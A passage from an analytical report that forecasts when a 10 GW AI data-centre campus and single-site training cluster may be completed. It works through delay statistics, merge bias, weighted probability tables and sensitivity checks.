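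Records for data centres cover only a short period, and estimates of how often projects run late differ. The research firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Latitude Media. nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem* reports that 60% slip by more than three months, but nPlan sells schedule forecasting and may benefit from a high figure. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports that a satellite analysis firm judged about 40% of US sites to be at risk of delay, though OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy replied that their projects were on schedule.

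Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that such figures exaggerate the problem, because most of the late capacity belongs to speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, but the argument is sound, because a project with permits, equipment and money is much less likely to slip than one that has only been announced. PORTS-Pike is between the two, since it has a tenant but its gas plants have not been approved.

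The estimate needs a separate allowance for cancellation, because overrun records normally cover only finished projects. O'Brien, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, expects half of all proposed data centres above 100 MW to be built, and half of those to reach their planned power, which gives a typical proposal a one-in-four chance of reaching full size. Of the projects proposed between 2021 and 2024, only 3% had been cancelled by January 2026, but another 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled.

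Cancellations have become more common since then. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments rejected or banned 11, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects were worth $64 billion in total, or about $4 billion each, so they were far smaller than a 10 GW campus. Fortune (2026) counts 75 projects in the first quarter, but that includes delays.

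### Why delays do not simply add up

Developers arrange buildings, power and chips at the same time, and a campus can run as soon as it has all three, so the last to arrive sets the date. Delays add up only when one task has to wait for another. For example, if a permit comes six months late and construction then takes six months too long, the building is a year late.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Oracle gave up on permits for gas turbines at Stargate New Mexico in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead. The fuel cells need gas from the same new pipeline as the turbines, and that pipeline then lost its route to fast approval. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, and finishing the buildings early would not make the site operational before it has power.

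A campus should be expected later than the latest expected date for any single input, because any of the inputs could turn out to be the slow one. Suppose buildings, power and chips are all due on the same day, and each is equally likely to be on time, 12 months late or 24 months late, independently of the others. Each input is 12 months late on average, but a campus that needs all three is 20 months late on average.

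| Delay of the whole campus | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 27 |
| 12 months | 7 in 27 |
| 24 months | 19 in 27 |

The campus is on time only if all three inputs are, which has a chance of ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓. Its average delay is 20 months:

(7 × 12 + 19 × 24) ÷ 27 = 20

Adding the three averages gives 36 months, which is too long, and using only one gives 12, which is too short.

Project planners call this effect merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, a guide from the US government's audit office, gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is only 36%, and adding a third test lowers it to 22%. For one Coast Guard ship, a single milestone depended on 57 tasks.

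The effect is weaker when inputs share a cause of delay. If a loss of investor confidence held up buildings, power and chips equally, the average delay in the example would fall back to 12 months. On the example's scale, the average delay for a 10 GW campus is probably between 12 and 20 months, because some problems, such as a shortage of money, would delay every input and others, such as a pipeline dispute, would not.

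### A worked estimate

The probabilities below are illustrative. They are judgements based on the evidence so far, and a reader who disagrees can change any of them and repeat the sums. The campus estimate assumes that:

- 8 GW of IT power counts as 10 GW of facility power.
- Fairwater opens at the end of 2028, about seven months late.
- After that, the record doubles every 10 to 12 months ("fast growth") or every 20 months ("slow growth"). Fast growth reaches 8 GW between mid-2030 and autumn 2030, and slow growth in early 2032.
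- If neither happens, the first 10 GW campus is a project with a long schedule, either PORTS-Pike or something like it. It finishes in late 2032 at the earliest and more likely around mid-2035.
- There is a 15% chance that nobody completes a 10 GW campus before 2040, because companies link smaller sites, run out of money or face a political ban.

The table gives each route a weight, then the chance that a campus on that route is complete by the end of each year.

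| Route | Weight | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 20% | 10% | 60% | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Slow growth | 35% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Long schedule | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| None before 2040 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted total** | 100% | 2% | 16% | 35% | 45% | 56% | 71% |

For 2032, for example, the sum is 0.20 × 95% + 0.35 × 70% + 0.30 × 5% = 45%.

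Fast growth gets a low weight because builders would have to work several times faster than they have at any site so far, and large turbines ordered now would not arrive until 2031. Slow growth gets the highest weight because it follows current plans. The weight on a long schedule is a little above O'Brien's one in four because another campus could take the place of the one in Ohio.

To count as a single-site training cluster, a 10 GW campus also needs a network that connects its chips for training. The estimate assumes a 70% chance that a campus qualifies, because its owner might split it between tenants or take old chips off the training network. The assumed chance rises to 80% by 2035, because a second campus might qualify even if the first did not. Multiplying the 45% chance of a campus by the end of 2032 by 0.70 gives about a 32% chance of a cluster by then.

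Linked sites need enough combined capacity and a company that wants to use it for a single training run. If OpenAI's seven Stargate sites are delayed by the same proportion as Abilene was, they will approach 10 GW in autumn 2029 instead of late 2028, and the New Mexico site could take longer.

| End of year | Enough capacity is ready to link | If so, a company wants the run and clears the sites | Both |
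|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 2029 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2030 | 75% | 55% | 41% |
| 2032 | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 2035 | 95% | 92% | 87% |

**A fleet** here means the capacity that one AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, uses. The largest cloud companies may already have 10 GW if all their ordinary computing counts. Forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each at the end of 2026. A fleet that starts at 5.5 GW and doubles once a year would reach 10 GW in November 2027, or in early 2028 with a few months of delay.

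The next table puts the four estimates together, with those above 5% rounded to the nearest 5%. The median is the date when the probability reaches 50%, found by linear interpolation between the calculated years.

| Event | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's fleet | 40% | 85% | 95% | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% | Early 2028 |
| Linked sites | under 1% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 85% | Mid-2031 |
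| Campus | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 15% | 45% | 70% | Mid-2033 |
| Single-site training cluster | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 10% | 30% | 55% | Early 2035 |

We can't calculate an average date for the campus or the cluster, because this estimate leaves some chance that each won't arrive before 2040. That chance is more than 10% for each, so there is also no year before 2040 by which either is 90% likely to have arrived.

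### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones deserve the most attention.

| Change | Campus median | Cluster median |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mid-2033 | Early 2035 |
| Fairwater opens on time | Early 2033 | Early 2035 |
| No chance of "none before 2040", other weights scaled up | Autumn 2032 | Spring 2034 |
| 15 points of weight move from long schedule to fast growth | Spring 2032 | Spring 2034 |
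| 15 points move from fast growth to long schedule | Summer 2034 | Autumn 2035 |
| 90% chance that a campus qualifies as a cluster (95% by 2035) | Mid-2033 | End of 2033 |
| 50% chance (60% by 2035) | Mid-2033 | After 2035 |

The estimated date for a campus depends most on whether someone soon starts a project much larger than today's. The date for a training cluster depends most on whether the owner networks the whole campus, the assumption with the least evidence behind it. Fairwater's exact opening date barely affects either estimate, though it is much easier to track than those two assumptions.

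### Common errors

| Error | Effect on the forecast | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a fleet as a single-site cluster | Too early | 7 years |
| Reading first power as completion | Too early | 4 years for PORTS-Pike |
| Comparing a site's facility power with a target in IT power | Too early | 3 months at 10-month doublings, 6 months at 20-month ones |
| Using the average delay of one input for the whole project | Too early | 8 months in the example above |
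| Adding up delays that run in parallel | Too late | 16 months in the example above |
| Adding a 36% overrun to the growth trend | Too late | 10 months |
| Treating announcements as independent evidence | Too confident, and usually too early | Depends on how many share a source |

The last error, and the hardest to spot, is counting the same evidence more than once. OpenAI, SB Energy and Nvidia have all published plans for the Ohio campus, but these plans depend on the same construction schedule, so they should not be counted as three separate pieces of evidence for 2032.

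Reports of delay can overlap in the same way, and counting them separately makes a forecast too late. In February, *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reported Sightline's estimate that up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported roughly the same figure from another firm, Currence. Both firms also gave build times of 12 to 18 months, with 16 GW planned for the year and 5 GW under construction. The two estimates probably share data, so a forecaster should count them once.

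### What should change the estimate

The sizes below come from changing the worked estimate, so they are as illustrative as the estimate itself.

| Observation | Campus median | Cluster median |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has permits, turbines and money for 8 GW of IT power on one site, due before 2031 | 15 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
| Builders start a site of at least 4 GW of IT power, due by the end of 2029 | 7 months earlier | 5 months earlier |
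| Ohio approves the first gas plant and SB Energy closes loans for several buildings | 2 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| The owner or tenant of a planned 10 GW campus commits to one training network across it | No change | 15 months earlier |
| Fairwater slips by another six months | 4 months later | 1–2 months later |
| SB Energy stops at nine buildings | 5 months later | Past 2035 |
| By the end of 2028, nobody is building a site above 4 GW of IT power | 13 months later | 7 months later |
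| A US moratorium doubles the chance of no campus before 2040 | 14 months later | Past 2035 |

How far to move the estimate also depends on how firm the news is. A revised date for a nearly finished building deserves a lot of trust, much more than a new date for a campus without permits. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a delay of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November, and the site reached full capacity on 1 November.

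A forecaster should not add these changes together when several events happen at once. It is safer to revise the weights and yearly chances and recalculate the totals. For example, if SB Energy closes its loans in the same month that another developer secures 8 GW of turbines, the other developer will probably finish first, so the Ohio news makes little difference.
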